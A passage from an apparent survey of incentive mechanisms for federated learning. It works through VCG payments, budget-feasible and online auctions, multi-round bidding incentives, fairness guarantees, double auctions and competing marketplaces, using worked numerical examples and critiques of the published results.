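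Chen and Wang (2026) prove the general result for this kind of problem in *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents*. If one of N owners multiplies its updates by a factor a, its distance to the shared estimate is multiplied by N / (a + N − 1). For C, N / (a + N − 1) is 3/4, so its distance falls from 8 to 6. The average error over all owners rises.

A VCG payment can remove the temptation to overstate by charging each owner for the harm its participation does to the others. Suppose each unit of squared error costs a hospital one unit of money. Without hospital C, the estimate would be 10 and hospitals A and B would have no error.

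| | C is honest | C doubles its updates |
|---|---|---|
| Shared estimate | 14 | 16 |
| C's squared error | 64 | 36 |
| Squared errors of A and B together | 32 | 72 |
| C's payment | 32 | 72 |
| C's error plus its payment | **96** | 108 |

C now does better by being honest. It also does better by joining than by leaving, because an estimate of 10 would give it a squared error of 144.

*Faithful Edge Federated Learning* (Zhang, Wei and Berry, 2021) builds payments of this kind into federated learning. It calls a mechanism faithful if no owner gains by departing from the algorithm, either in what it computes or in what it reports. The paper finds that owners with unusual data and relatively many examples have the most to gain from tampering or leaving. This is a problem for a buyer, who often can't get similar data from anyone else.

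Exact VCG payments for 1,000 phones would take 1,001 training runs, one with everybody and one without each phone. Zhang and colleagues approximate the payments in time that grows only logarithmically with the number of owners. A second version groups owners into clusters and adds noise to protect privacy, and its designer can trade privacy against the number of training steps and the accuracy of the payments. Both versions assume a trustworthy server and ignore the owners' computing costs. A real market would have to combine these charges with payments for data and computing, and the charges might cancel the payments for the owners a buyer most wants to attract.

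In the hospital example, the charges would add up to 48, because A and B would also pay 8 each, and the server would keep the money. Chen and Wang object to such surpluses and to the need for a server. In their design, owners send updates and payments directly to their neighbours in a network, and the payments always sum to zero. They prove that an owner's incentive to manipulate its updates shrinks to zero as training continues, so its total gain from cheating stays finite however long training lasts. Under several earlier schemes, that gain could grow without limit. The result is weaker than strict truthfulness, which would leave an owner nothing to gain from cheating. The proof covers owners who enlarge their updates or add noise to them, which a company might do to spoil a competitor's model. Chen and Wang tested the design on recognising handwritten characters and on predicting the next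 letter in Shakespeare.

### Pay what you contribute

*Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* proposes a payment rule that reimburses each organisation for its examples and adds a constant. The rule also protects against false reports about data. The paper's example shows why the organisations need a planner who relies on their reports. Alice and Bob each see mainly one kind of case, and the other's kind makes up 2% of their data. One example from each will usually teach the model both kinds. But if Bob contributes nothing, Alice needs about 50 examples on average to see one of Bob's cases. She will collect them if she must, so Bob has no reason to help.

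A planner can set better amounts if it knows each organisation's mix of data, but the organisations may want to misreport their mix to get a smaller share of the work. Reimbursement removes that reason to lie. If Alice misreported her mix, she would save nothing and might get a model that fails on her cases.

A simple case shows why the paper finds this to be essentially the only truthful rule. Suppose a training example costs an organisation 1 and the planner pays 0.9. The organisation loses 0.1 on every example, so it wants the planner to request fewer. Because the planner's fast method only approximates the cheapest plan, a slightly false report might lower the request from 100 examples to 99 and still leave the model accurate enough. If the planner paid 1.1, the organisation would instead try to raise the request to 101. Only a payment of exactly 1 removes both incentives to misreport.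 By the same argument, the payment cannot depend on how many examples the other organisation supplies.

The theorem covers only two organisations, and only payments that an organisation's own report can affect solely by changing the plan. It also requires the slack to exist around every plan in question, which the paper shows is true for some learning problems when both organisations supply many examples. The result is therefore narrower than the word "unique" suggests, and a payment that used the reports directly might still do better.

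The rule solves the problem of false data reports by assuming that organisations cannot misreport their costs. If an organisation could report its own cost per example, it would overstate it and keep the difference. The paper argues that costs are often public, for instance when a platform posts a price per label or meters the computing time. That is plausible for labelling but less so for the cost of lost privacy.

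The planner must also check that the organisations supply the examples. Otherwise an organisation could skip some of the work, keep the reimbursement, and rely on the slack in the plan to get a good enough model. The paper acknowledges this problem and suggests cryptographic proofs and auditable records of contributions.

The rule gives much weaker protection when owners sell to an outside buyer. The three hospitals do not use the company's model, so if the company reimbursed their exact costs, B would neither gain nor lose by exaggerating its data. A small side benefit from being chosen, such as prestige, would then be enough to make it lie.

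A planner that sets the constant below zero to recover some of the money in effect charges a membership fee. An organisation will accept any fee up to what it would spend on training a good enough model alone, so the fees can cover the whole cost if pooling saves enough work. But the cost of training alone depends on the organisation's data, and basing the fee on what the organisation reports about that data would give it a new reason to lie. A planner that cannot estimate this cost another way must either set a low fee and find the rest of the money elsewhere, or risk driving members away.

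## Auctions over many rounds with a fixed budget

A training run can take dozens or hundreds of rounds, and the buyer usually fixes its budget before the first one. Some owners leave during the run and new ones arrive. An auction designed for a single round can commit the buyer to more than its budget, spend the budget too early, or give owners a reason to bid with later rounds in mind.

### Payments that fit a budget

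VCG payments can far exceed the buyer's budget. *Budget Feasible Mechanisms* (Singer, 2010) gives an example in which all owners have equally useful data, but one has a cost equal to the budget and the rest have tiny costs. VCG hires all the cheap owners and pays each of them the entire budget, because each could have asked for almost that much and still won. With 100 cheap owners, the buyer owes 100 times its budget.

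Singer's alternative for equally useful data ranks the bids from lowest to highest and hires the first k owners, where k is the largest number for which the k-th bid is at most the budget divided by k. Each winner receives the smaller of the budget divided by k and the lowest losing bid. Suppose the budget is 12 and four owners bid their costs of 2, 3, 4 and 6. The auction hires the first three, because the third bid is no more than 12/3 but the fourth is more than 12/4, and each receives 4.

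| k | k-th lowest bid | Budget divided by k | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 | Yes |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | Yes |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | No |

Three owners win and receive 4 each, which uses the whole budget. The owner with a cost of 2 would receive 4 for any bid up to 4 and lose with a higher one, so it has no reason to bid above its cost.

Capping payments at the lowest losing bid also helps deter owners from bidding below their cost. Suppose two owners bid 2 and 5, and a third has a cost of 5.5. If the two winners each received half the budget, or 6, the third owner could bid 4.9, displace the owner who bid 5, and make a profit. With the cap, it would receive only 5 and lose money.

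Singer proves that this rule always hires at least half as many owners as a buyer could afford if it knew every cost, and that no truthful rule can guarantee more. The rule hires exactly half as many when, for example, the budget is 12 and two owners have costs of 1 and 11. A buyer who knew these costs would hire both owners, while the rule hires only the cheaper one and pays it 11.

When owners' data differs in value but does not overlap, the rule ranks owners by value per euro and caps each winner's payment at a share of the budget proportional to the value of its data. Overlapping data is harder to handle, because what an owner adds depends on its place in the ranking, which its own bid affects. For this case, *Compensation Design* (2026) cites a 2025 auction by Han and Lu that always gets at least 26% of the value a fully informed buyer could get.

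No such guarantee exists for data that is useful only in combination. Singer's example is a corkscrew and many bottles of wine. A truthful auction must buy the corkscrew at any price within the budget, so its owner gets all the money and none is left for the wine. A hospital that held the only diagnoses for everyone else's scans would be in the same position as the corkscrew's owner.

These auctions maximise the model's value rather than social welfare. If the company in the hospital market had a budget of 50 and knew all the costs, it would hire all three hospitals for 45 and get a model worth 100. Welfare would be 55, compared with 60 if it hired only A and C, because leftover money has no value under this goal.

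### One auction for the whole run

*A Truthful Procurement Auction for Incentivizing Heterogeneous Clients in Federated Learning* (Zhou, Pang and colleagues, 2021) describes an auction that hires owners for an entire run but lets each train in only some of its rounds. The auction has no budget and aims for the lowest social cost at which every round has the K owners it needs.

Each bid states a price, a period when the owner is available, how many rounds it will train in that period, and its local accuracy θ. As in the auction of Le and colleagues, a higher θ means less careful training, and the highest θ among the winners sets the minimum number of rounds, 1/(1 − θ). The number of rounds therefore depends on who wins, and who can win depends on the number of rounds. The auction handles this circularity by trying every possible number of rounds:

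1. **Fix the number of rounds, T.** Discard bids with a θ above 1 − 1/T, which is 0.8 for five rounds, and bids from devices too slow for the time limit.
2. **Work out each bid's cost per place.** A bid goes to the rounds in its period that have the fewest owners so far. The auctioneer divides its price by the number of unfilled places it would take.
3. **Hire the cheapest bid per place, and repeat** until every round has K owners.
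4. **Pay each winner** the next-lowest cost per place times the number of places it fills.
5. **Repeat for other values of T** and keep the cheapest result.

In the paper's example, each of three rounds needs one owner. Owner 1 asks 2 for either round 1 or round 2, owner 2 asks 6 for rounds 2 and 3, and owner 3 asks 5 for any two rounds. Their costs per round are 2, 3 and 2.5. Owner 1 wins round 1 and receives 2.5. Owner 3 then wins rounds 2 and 3 and receives 2 × 3 = 6, because owner 2 asked 3 per round. The social cost is 7 and the payments total 8.5.

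Zhou and colleagues call these payments critical, but they are not always the highest bids with which the winners would still have won. Suppose two rounds need one owner each, and three owners who can each train once have costs of 2, 5 and 9. The owner with a cost of 2 wins first and is paid 5. If it bids 6 instead, it wins second, after the owner with a cost of 5, and is paid 9. Lying earns it an extra 4, so the auction is not truthful as published. Both winners should be paid 9, because each would still have won with any bid below 9. A full correction would also have to check whether a higher bid makes a different number of rounds cheaper.

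The simulations had 1,000 owners with five bids each, up to 50 rounds, and 20 owners per round.

| Compared with | How it chooses | Reduction in social cost |
|---|---|---|
| Simple greedy rule | Lowest price per round offered, even if other owners already fill those rounds | 10% |
| Online rule | Sets a price for each round, then picks the owners and schedules that gain most from it | 40% |
| First come, first served | Earliest start date, whatever the price | 75% |

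The 75% saving is relative to a rule that ignores prices, so the 10% figure is a better measure of what the design adds. In tests with a fixed number of rounds, the design's cost was at most 1.3 times the optimum. The experiments measured costs, payments and running time, but not the accuracy of a trained model.

### Owners who arrive during training

An auction like this has to collect every bid before training starts. An online auction accepts or rejects each owner on arrival, without knowing who will come later. The textbook approach turns away the first arrivals and uses their bids to learn a fair price, but this gives owners a reason to arrive late, and training may never begin.

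*Online Auction-Based Incentive Mechanism Design for Horizontal Federated Learning with Budget Constraint* (Zhang, Wu and Pan, 2022) avoids this by keeping rejected owners in the pool. Before the first round, the buyer spends up to a set share of its budget (35% in the experiments) on the owners already present, using Singer's rule with bids divided by reputation. It then splits owners into two groups by identity number. Before each round, it applies Singer's rule to one group's bids with part of the budget, and uses the result as the price threshold for the other group.

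Suppose one group's bids produce a threshold of 4 per unit of reputation. An owner in the other group with a reputation of 0.5 can win a place if it asks for at most 2 per round, and it then receives at least 2 in every remaining round. Its own bid does not affect its threshold. If the threshold rises later, owners already at work are paid more, so an owner gains nothing by waiting for a better price.

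This holds only while money remains. A raise takes less of the budget than a new hire, so when funds are short, an owner might bid below its cost to secure a place, expecting a raise later. The proofs of truthfulness therefore assume a sufficient budget.

In simulations of 100 owners over ten rounds, the online auction got less reputation for its money than a method given every cost in advance. It still came close to RRAFL, the reputation-based auction mentioned earlier, which collects all bids before it starts. In another test, half of the 30 owners had correct labels and the rest had many wrong ones. When the task was to train on pictures of clothing, 94% of the owners hired by the online auction had correct labels, compared with 90% for RRAFL, 48% for random selection and 33% for always taking the lowest bids. The lowest-bid rule did worse than random selection because owners with bad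 labels also bid less.

Theory gives a much gloomier picture of what a buyer can lose by deciding on the spot. Charalampopoulos, Fotakis and Tolias (2026), in *Repeated Descent*, study a buyer that makes each arriving owner a single take-it-or-leave-it offer:

offer = (budget / target value) × value the owner would add

With a budget of 12 and a target of 24, the buyer offers 0.5 for each unit of added value. If the target is far below what the market could supply, the buyer overpays and runs out of money early. If it is far too high, hardly anybody accepts. The method starts with the highest plausible target, halves it until the buyer has collected enough value, and then starts again from the highest target, without ever estimating the right target directly.

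When owners arrive in random order and their data has diminishing returns, the method guarantees 1/1,046 of the value available to a buyer who knew every cost. The first guarantee of this kind, in *A Competitive Posted-Price Mechanism for Online Budget-Feasible Auctions* (2025), was more than 200 times weaker. Both guarantees are for the worst possible market, so it is hard to infer the typical loss from them. The gap between the newer guarantee and the 26% possible when the buyer sees all bids before choosing may be due as much to the difficulty of the proofs as to the value lost by deciding early.

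### Spreading the money over the rounds

The simplest plan is to divide the budget evenly across rounds. *Hire When You Need to* (Tan, 2023) starts from this split but lets unspent money roll over. While the model improves on schedule, the buyer hires only the lowest bidder. When progress falls short, the buyer spends more, and only on data owners with a good reputation.

A running figure Q, which Tan calls regret, controls the spending:

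new Q = Q + (cost of hiring only reputable owners, if progress is too slow) − (amount just spent)

Q never falls below zero. When it is positive, the buyer may spend up to Q plus the cost of hiring reputable owners, minus a constant V, as far as the budget allows. Tan's experiments had a budget of 400 for 80 rounds, or 5 per round, and a V of 1. Suppose the buyer spends 2 in each of the first six rounds, and the model then stalls. If reputable owners cost 12, Q becomes 12 − 2 = 10, and the buyer may spend 10 + 12 − 1 = 21 in round seven. It has 23 available, 18 from savings and 5 from the new round. Read literally, the published rollover formula would add the earlier savings again in every round, and the buyer would eventually overspend, so the buyer should carry forward only the latest balance.

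| Dataset | Cost with gradual recruitment | Cost with RRAFL | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 359 | 397 | 10% |
| Pictures of clothing | 291 | 387 | 25% |
| Handwritten characters | 239 | 375 | 36% |

The new method cost about 24% less than RRAFL on average. The abstract's figure of 33.65% is how much more RRAFL cost on average, as a percentage of the new method's cost. The buyer's utility rose by about 3%. RRAFL is easy to beat on cost because it hires as many reputable owners as each round's budget allows, even when the model is doing well.

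Gradual recruitment also gives newcomers a chance to join. Ignoring a discount on older rounds, an owner's reputation is (good rounds + 1) / (all rounds + 2), so it starts at 0.5. A newcomer passes the 0.7 threshold for a good reputation after two good rounds, but it can get those rounds only by being the lowest bidder.

### Bids that pay off later

Tan's buyer pays winners what they bid and shows every bidder all the bids after each round. The proof of truthfulness covers a single round, in which an owner does not yet know its rivals' bids, but by the next round the owner has seen them. An owner with a cost of 2 who sees that its nearest rival asked for 4 can bid 3.9 and nearly double its income. In catch-up rounds, the buyer hires any reputable owner whose bid fits within the spending limit, without comparing prices. Owners who learn to recognise these rounds will ask for as much as the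 limit allows.

Critical payments remove the reason to overstate costs within one auction, but not across several. Suppose the company runs its VCG auction once, then offers each winner 1 more than its first bid to do a second job. Hospital C, whose cost is 10, bids 10, receives 25 and makes a profit of 15. The company then offers it 11, for a profit of 1. If C had bid 20 in the first auction, it would still have won and received 25, and the second offer would have been 21. C's total profit would have been 26 instead of 16.

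A buyer can prevent this by never using an owner's past bids to set that owner's price, as Zhang and colleagues do with their two groups. Or the buyer can hold one auction for the whole run, which also saves time. *Compensation Design* calls repeated auctions impractical in large digital markets, for example a new auction each time a piece of content is used.

*Long-Term Client Selection for Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* describes an auction for vehicles with skewed data. The server keeps a running total of the samples used from each class, to find the classes that earlier rounds used too little. If training has used 900 images of stop signs and 300 of speed limits, the gap for speed limits is 600. The server also multiplies a vehicle's data score by 0.95 for every round the vehicle has already won, so that vehicles with less data get a turn.

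Each winning vehicle receives a preset reward minus a deposit. The server sets the deposit so that the vehicle's profit equals the welfare it adds in that round. The proof that no false report can raise this profit covers only one round at a time. Winning now lowers a vehicle's score later, so a vehicle can gain by losing on purpose.

Suppose two vehicles, with scores of 100 and 92 and negligible costs, compete for one place in each of two rounds. For simplicity, the class totals do not affect the scores.

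| Strategy of the stronger vehicle | Scores in round 1 | Profit | Scores in round 2 | Profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bid honestly twice | 100 against 92 | 8 | 95 against 92 | 3 | 11 |
| Lose round 1 | 100 against 92 | 0 | 100 against 87.4 | 12.6 | **12.6** |

Losing on purpose earns the vehicle 1.6 more and lowers the winners' total score from 195 to 192. The vehicle can do this without lying, by sitting out the first round. The paper argues that vehicles cannot predict their scores because they do not know one another's data or who won earlier. That is a reasonable argument about the class totals, but each vehicle knows how often it has won.

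A single VCG payment for both rounds would remove the stronger vehicle's reason to hold back. The best total is 195 with that vehicle and 92 + 87.4 = 179.4 without it, so its profit would be 15.6. To calculate the payment, the server would need to know in advance which vehicles will be available in later rounds, and vehicles come and go.

Few phone or car owners would work out such a strategy by hand. *Agent-oriented Joint Decision Support for Data Owners in Auction-based Federated Learning* (Tang, Yu and Li, 2024) proposes a method that helps owners with such decisions. Software that bids for an owner could find these gains routinely, so a proof that covers only one round will offer less protection as such tools spread.

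### Guaranteeing every owner some rounds

Suppose the hospital market repeats each round, and the company guarantees every hospital a minimum share of the rounds, including B, which would otherwise never win. The cost of this guarantee depends on whether B has to replace another hospital or can join as a third.

| Share guaranteed to each hospital | Average welfare with two hospitals per round | Average welfare if a third can join |
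|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 |
| 20% | 58 | 59 |
| 50% | 55 | 57.5 |
| Two-thirds | 51.7 | 56.7 |
| 100% | Impossible | 55 |

With two places per round, B first replaces A, which lowers welfare from 60 to 50 in those rounds. Participation guarantees above 50% also require rounds with A and B, which yield only 45. Hiring all three in every round gives more welfare than rotating two places equally, and it includes everyone each time. Many designs assume a fixed number of winners per round, which can therefore reduce welfare more than fairness requires.

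Travadi, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness Dynamics in Federated Learning*, study the same conflict among organisations that use the model themselves. To maximise welfare, their server would keep only members whose own gain from a round covers their cost, and those it removes never return. Payments between the remaining members then make each one's profit match its contribution. This selection rule can reduce welfare because it ignores a member's benefit to the others. For example, when the three hospitals share the model, A's share of the gain from its data is less than its cost, so the server would remove A even though the group is better off with it.

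The table also gives a round the same value regardless of who trained before. But an owner who rarely takes part may hold examples that the model has hardly seen, so giving that owner a turn can be worth the cost. The vehicle auction's designers tested this by also running it without the factor of 0.95. On CIFAR-10 photographs with heavily skewed data, final accuracy was 56.7% with the factor and 51.1% without it, though the version with the factor took 16 rounds to reach 45% accuracy, against 10 for the other. On pictures of clothing in the paper's other data split, the version without the factor finished slightly ahead, at 85.4% against 85.2%. Fairness seems to help most when the task is hard and the run is long enough to benefit from the extra variety.

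*Emulating Full Participation* (2024) explains the gain in similar terms. It finds that common measures of performance and fairness often conflict, and that a weighted sum of the two does not resolve the conflict. Choosing owners for the diversity of their data over the long run improved both. In *Fairness-aware reverse auction-based federated learning*, Tang and Yu (2025) adjust each owner's chance of selection according to its participation rate and reputation. Their method improved fairness by 23% over the best of six alternatives, and accuracy and cost by about 2% each. However, if sitting out raises an owner's later chances, the owner may have the same reason to hold back as the stronger vehicle above.

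A guarantee also weakens competition on price. If B must train in every fifth round, it wins that round whatever it bids, so there is no highest winning bid to set its critical payment. The company would need a price ceiling of at least 15 for those rounds, because B would decline any payment below its cost. Adding B to A and C raises the model's value by only 10, so the company would lose at least 5 in every round that B joins.

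## Several buyers competing for the same participants

Suppose a start-up enters the market, which has three hospitals. It wants a simpler model, worth 40 to it. Any one hospital's data is enough to produce this model, and a second hospital's data would add nothing. Each hospital has the staff and computers to train for only one buyer.

The best assignment sends A and C to the company, for a welfare of 60, and B to the start-up, for 40 − 15 = 25, which gives a total of 85. Hospital B, which lost every auction when the company was the only buyer, now has work, and the VCG payments to all three hospitals rise.

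| Hospital | Payment with the company alone | Payment with both buyers | Profit with both buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| B | 0 | 30 | 15 |
| C | 25 | 30 | 20 |

Without B, for example, the best assignment would be A to the company and C to the start-up, worth 70, so B receives 15 + (85 − 70) = 30. The company's bill rises from 55 to 70 for the same model, so it keeps 20 instead of 35. The start-up keeps 10.

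The buyers compete because the hospitals' capacity is limited. A scan can be reused for training, so if every hospital had the capacity to serve both buyers, the start-up would hire C, the cheapest, and welfare would be 90.

### Why two-sided honesty costs money

These payments assume that both buyers report honestly what the models are worth to them. VCG can make honesty the buyers' best choice too, by charging each buyer the amount by which its presence lowers everyone else's total welfare. Without the company, C would work for the start-up and the others' welfare would be 30. With the company, it is the start-up's 40 minus the hospitals' costs of 45, or −5, so the company pays the difference of 35. By the same calculation, the start-up pays 60 − 45 = 15. The buyers pay 50 in total and the hospitals receive 100, so someone else has to supply the other 50.

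A better rule cannot remove this problem in general. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) studies one buyer and one seller of a single item, each of whom knows only its own valuation. It shows that if either might value the item more, no mechanism without an outside subsidy can be truthful, individually rational, budget-balanced and efficient, meaning that they trade exactly when the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

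The result is strong because its conditions are weak. Honesty only has to be the best strategy on average over the other side's possible valuations, and the mechanism only has to break even on average (Wang, 2022).

Under the midpoint rule for double auctions, misreporting can prevent worthwhile trades. Suppose a company's value and a hospital's cost are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and they trade at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the ask. With a value of 60 and a cost of 40, honest reports would lead to a trade at 50. But the company can gain by bidding below its value, and the hospital by asking more than its cost. In the equilibrium that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson worked out in 1983, the company bids 48.3 and the hospital asks 51.7, so they miss a trade worth 20. They trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 25, which loses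 about 16% of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no unsubsidised mechanism does better in this case.

*Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites a series of studies, beginning in 1985, showing that the efficiency loss approaches zero as the numbers of buyers and sellers increase.

### McAfee's rule

McAfee's *A dominant strategy double auction* (1992) gives up a little efficiency to keep the other three properties. Suppose three buyers value a unit of training at 10, 8 and 7, and three owners can each supply one unit at costs of 2, 4 and 12.

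1. **Pair the highest values with the lowest costs.** The pairs 10 and 2, and 8 and 4, are worthwhile. The pair 7 and 12 is not. Welfare could reach 8 + 4 = 12.
2. **Average the value and cost of the first pair left out.** This gives (7 + 12)/2 = 9.5.
3. **Test that price on the last worthwhile pair.** If it lies between their cost and value, here between 4 and 8, every worthwhile pair trades at it.
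4. **Otherwise, cancel the last worthwhile trade and use its two bids as prices.** The remaining buyers pay 8 and the remaining owners receive 4.

Since a price of 9.5 is too high for the buyer with a value of 8, the auctioneer cancels that trade. The buyer with a value of 10 pays 8, the owner with a cost of 2 receives 4, and the auctioneer keeps the difference of 4. Welfare is 8 instead of 12. If the third owner's cost were 8 instead of 12, the price in step 2 would be 7.5 and both trades would go ahead.

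No buyer or seller that trades can change its own price. The buyer with a value of 8 could keep its trade by bidding 9.5, but it would then pay 9.5. The rule cancels at most one trade, always the least valuable. The loss is therefore large in this example, but it could not exceed 1% of welfare in a market with 100 worthwhile trades.

The total welfare of 8 includes the auctioneer's 4, which leaves the buyer and the owner with 2 each. Segal-Halevi, Hassidim and Aumann (2016), in *SBBA*, point out that this gap between the prices can take up almost all the gains from trade, and they propose a variant that leaves no money with the auctioneer.

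McAfee's rule fits computing time better than data because it treats all units as interchangeable. The company in the hospital market, for example, wants A and C together and would gain much less from A and B.

### Turning usefulness into a bid

A forward auction offers one owner at a time to several buyers. *Utility-Maximizing Bidding Strategy for Data Consumers in Auction-based Federated Learning* (Tang and Yu, 2023) presents *Fed-Bidder*, which calculates a buyer's bid from three inputs.

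The first is the owner's estimated usefulness, s = ln(1 + θ·q). Here q is a list of facts about the owner, such as its identity and amount of data, and θ is a list of weights. The buyer fits the weights to its earlier purchases, using the contribution it measured after training. The second is the chance that a bid of b wins, which the simpler version of *Fed-Bidder* takes to be b / (c + b). The constant c is the bid that wins half the time. The third is a multiplier λ, which starts at 0 and rises until the buyer's expected spending fits its budget. The bid that maximises expected usefulness minus expected payments is then

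b = √(c² + s × c / (1 + λ)) − c

With c = 10, three owners of different usefulness would attract these bids:

| Usefulness | Bid with ample money (λ = 0) | Chance of winning | Bid with a tight budget (λ = 1) | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10.0 | 50% | 5.8 | 37% |
| 80 | 20.0 | 67% | 12.4 | 55% |
| 240 | 40.0 | 80% | 26.1 | 72% |

The buyer expects to spend about 50 euros on the three owners when it has ample money and 28 with the tight budget. Tripling an owner's usefulness from 80 to 240 only doubles the bid, because each extra euro raises the chance of winning by less than the one before.

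The formula assumes that the winner pays its own bid. Under a second-price rule, the best bid would be s / (1 + λ), which is proportional to usefulness. The formula also values each owner separately, so a buyer that had already hired hospital A would still bid the full amount for hospital B's overlapping data.

Tang and Yu tested *Fed-Bidder* with 100 data owners, each holding 1,000 to 10,000 examples, and blurred the data of half of them. Six buyers competed with a budget of 50, 150 or 300 each. Two used versions of *Fed-Bidder*. The others bid a constant amount, a random amount, a random amount below the owner's usefulness, or an amount proportional to that usefulness.

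The proportional rule was the strongest competing method. The paper reports that *Fed-Bidder* bought 12.11% more data than this rule, paid 21.87% less per 1,000 examples, and trained models that were 1.57% more accurate. The detailed results for the simpler version instead average about 17% more data and a 14% lower price, and they vary widely. With a budget of 300, the simpler version bought 47% more handwritten digits than the proportional rule on the MNIST dataset but only 1% more on a similar set, EMNIST.

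*Fed-Bidder* maximises the utility of the one buyer that uses it. A lower price just moves money from owners to that buyer, so welfare rises only if the owners end up with buyers who value them more. The formula also treats the rivals' behaviour as fixed, so its estimated chances of winning would be out of date if every buyer adopted it.

### When bidders learn to bid low

Buyers who meet repeatedly may do better by not competing. Suppose two companies each value the work of two hospitals at 20 per hospital, and neither hospital will work for less than 5. In a second-price auction with honest bids, each hospital earns 20 and the companies gain nothing. If instead each company bids its full 20 for only one hospital, each hospital earns 5 and each company gains 15. Neither company can profit by breaking the arrangement, because it would have to pay 20 to win the other hospital. Welfare stays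 the same as long as both hospitals take part, but lower prices may drive data owners out of the market.

Tang and Yu's 2023 paper *Competitive-Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Auction-based Federated Learning* addressed this danger for software that learns to bid by trial and error. In their design, MARL-AFL, each buyer has a bidding agent that takes in the remaining budget, how useful the data owner on offer is, and the number of auctions left. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

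During training, MARL-AFL shares the value of every purchase among all the buyers in proportion to e^(bid/τ), where a larger constant τ makes them cooperate more. Suppose a data owner is worth 20 to the winner and two buyers bid 10 and 6. With τ at 4, the value used in the experiments, they receive credit of 14.6 and 5.4. With τ at 1, they receive 19.6 and 0.4, which is close to pure competition. Sharing discourages wasteful rivalry, but it also rewards buyers for auctions they lose, which gives all of them a reason to bid low.

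A second agent for each buyer therefore learns a personal price floor. The two agents earn something from an auction only if the bid exceeds the floor. The bidding agent then earns its share of the credit, and the floor agent earns the price paid. The floor agent thus gains from a higher price only while the floor stays below the bid. *A Cooperative-Competitive Multi-Agent Framework for Auto-bidding in Online Advertising* (2021) had used the same method for advertisements. It warned that a floor agent rewarded only with the payment would raise the floor so far that welfare could fall.

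The floor affects bids only through the training of the buyer's software, because it is private to that software and the auctioneer never enforces it. A company that wanted to collude could train its bidding software without a floor. A minimum price set by each owner, or by the auctioneer, would bind every buyer.

To build up a bidding history, Tang and Yu simulated markets with 10,000 owners and 120 buyers that used a mixture of older strategies. They then compared seven markets of five buyers each, with every buyer in a market using the same strategy. Some of the results were:

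| Strategy | Photographs (CIFAR-10): value to buyers | Photographs: total paid | Handwritten letters: value to buyers | Letters: total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant bid | 569 | 648 | 127 | 212 |
| Proportional to usefulness | 734 | 653 | 745 | 595 |
| Bidding Machine (advertising software) | 1,093 | 885 | 996 | 852 |
| Reinforcement learning for a single buyer | 1,036 | 725 | 1,035 | 859 |
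| MARL-AFL | 1,204 | 858 | 1,245 | 902 |

Across six datasets, MARL-AFL raised the value to buyers by 12.2%, payments by 1.9% and model accuracy by 3.4% over the best alternative. The paper calls the value to buyers "social welfare", but this measure leaves out the owners' costs. The experiments also include no version without floor agents, so they show that the whole system works well, but not how much collusion there would have been without the floors or how much of it the floors prevented.

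### When owners outnumber the work

Buyers compete hard only while suitable owners are scarce. *Federated Learning Incentive Mechanism under Buyers' Auction Market* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) studies a market with so many owners that the buyer can set the terms. The buyer offers a menu of contracts, each pairing a level of model improvement with a payment, and then keeps the owners with the best reputations.

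An owner's cost is 100q² / (1 + 2θ), where q is its output and θ is its efficiency, spread evenly from 0 to 1. (The paper's figures are multiplied by 100 here.) Each unit of output is worth 100 to the buyer. If the buyer knew θ, it would ask for the output at which the last unit costs 100 and pay the owner's cost. If only the owner knows θ, an efficient owner could claim to be inefficient and keep the difference between the payment and its actual cost, so the buyer has to leave it a profit, called an information rent. To keep these rents down, the buyer asks less efficient owners for less output than it would if it knew θ.

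| Efficiency θ | Output if θ is known | Output if θ is private | Cost of that output | Rent | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 2.8 | 0 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 22.2 | 6.5 | 28.7 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 75.0 | 24.1 | 99.1 |

The rents in this table come from the standard theory. The published payment formula gives the most efficient owner no rent, so this owner could earn 18.5 by claiming an efficiency of 0.5.

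This menu maximises the buyer's profit, not welfare. With these numbers, private information cuts the buyer's average profit from 50 to 36 per owner, and welfare from 50 to 44, because less efficient owners do too little. In the experiments, however, the buyer's profit fell by less than 2% when efficiency was private. The simulated owners evidently did not behave much like those in the theory, so the small gap is weak evidence about real rents. With ten owners selected, the buyer's profit was 3% to 4% higher than in two simpler auctions on handwritten digits and 13% to 22% higher on photographs.

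The menu's payments do not depend on the number of owners, so it makes little use of competition among them. An auction such as *FMore* would use that competition, because owners' mark-ups shrink as more of them bid.

### Marketplaces that compete for owners

With several buyers, the auctioneer has to match owners to buyers, and it may also care about its own income. One 2023 design, CAB, chooses winners whose combined utility, including the platform's, is positive. After training, it settles payments by bargaining so that the platform does not make a loss. Other designs use double auctions or treat the matching as a packing problem in which each owner has limited capacity.

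Auctioneers can also be rivals. ARAS-AFL, from Tang and Yu, in *Reputation-aware Revenue Allocation for Auction-based Federated Learning*, helps a marketplace decide what share of the buyers' money to pass on to owners. Buyers favour the marketplaces with the most owners. Owners favour those with the best reputation, which depends on how often past participants earned at least their usual income. ARAS-AFL sets the amount paid to owners as

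last period's payout + growth in the number of owners − accumulated regret − a small constant

The regret term grows when owners leave, and faster if the marketplace had raised their pay. In the experiments, the share stayed between 30% and 50%. Suppose a marketplace paid out 4,000 last period, has gained 30 owners and has a regret term of zero. It now pays out about 4,030, whether its revenue is 10,000 or 12,000. If it had lost 30 owners, it would pay out less than before, which seems counterproductive if it wants to win them back.

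In one test, 600 owners faced 2,000 training tasks at a time. On the handwritten digits, the marketplace using ARAS-AFL ended with an average of 414 owners, compared with 158 for one that chose its share at random and 31 for one that always paid the minimum. In a second test, 1,000 owners faced only 80 tasks, and the gaps were smaller. Over both tests, revenue was 49% higher than under the best alternative and the number of owners nearly doubled. The experiments did not include a marketplace that always paid the full 50%, which would have been a stronger baseline.

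ARAS-AFL maximises the marketplaces' revenue, subject to keeping regret stable. Attracting owners from one marketplace to another raises welfare only if the owners are more useful there.

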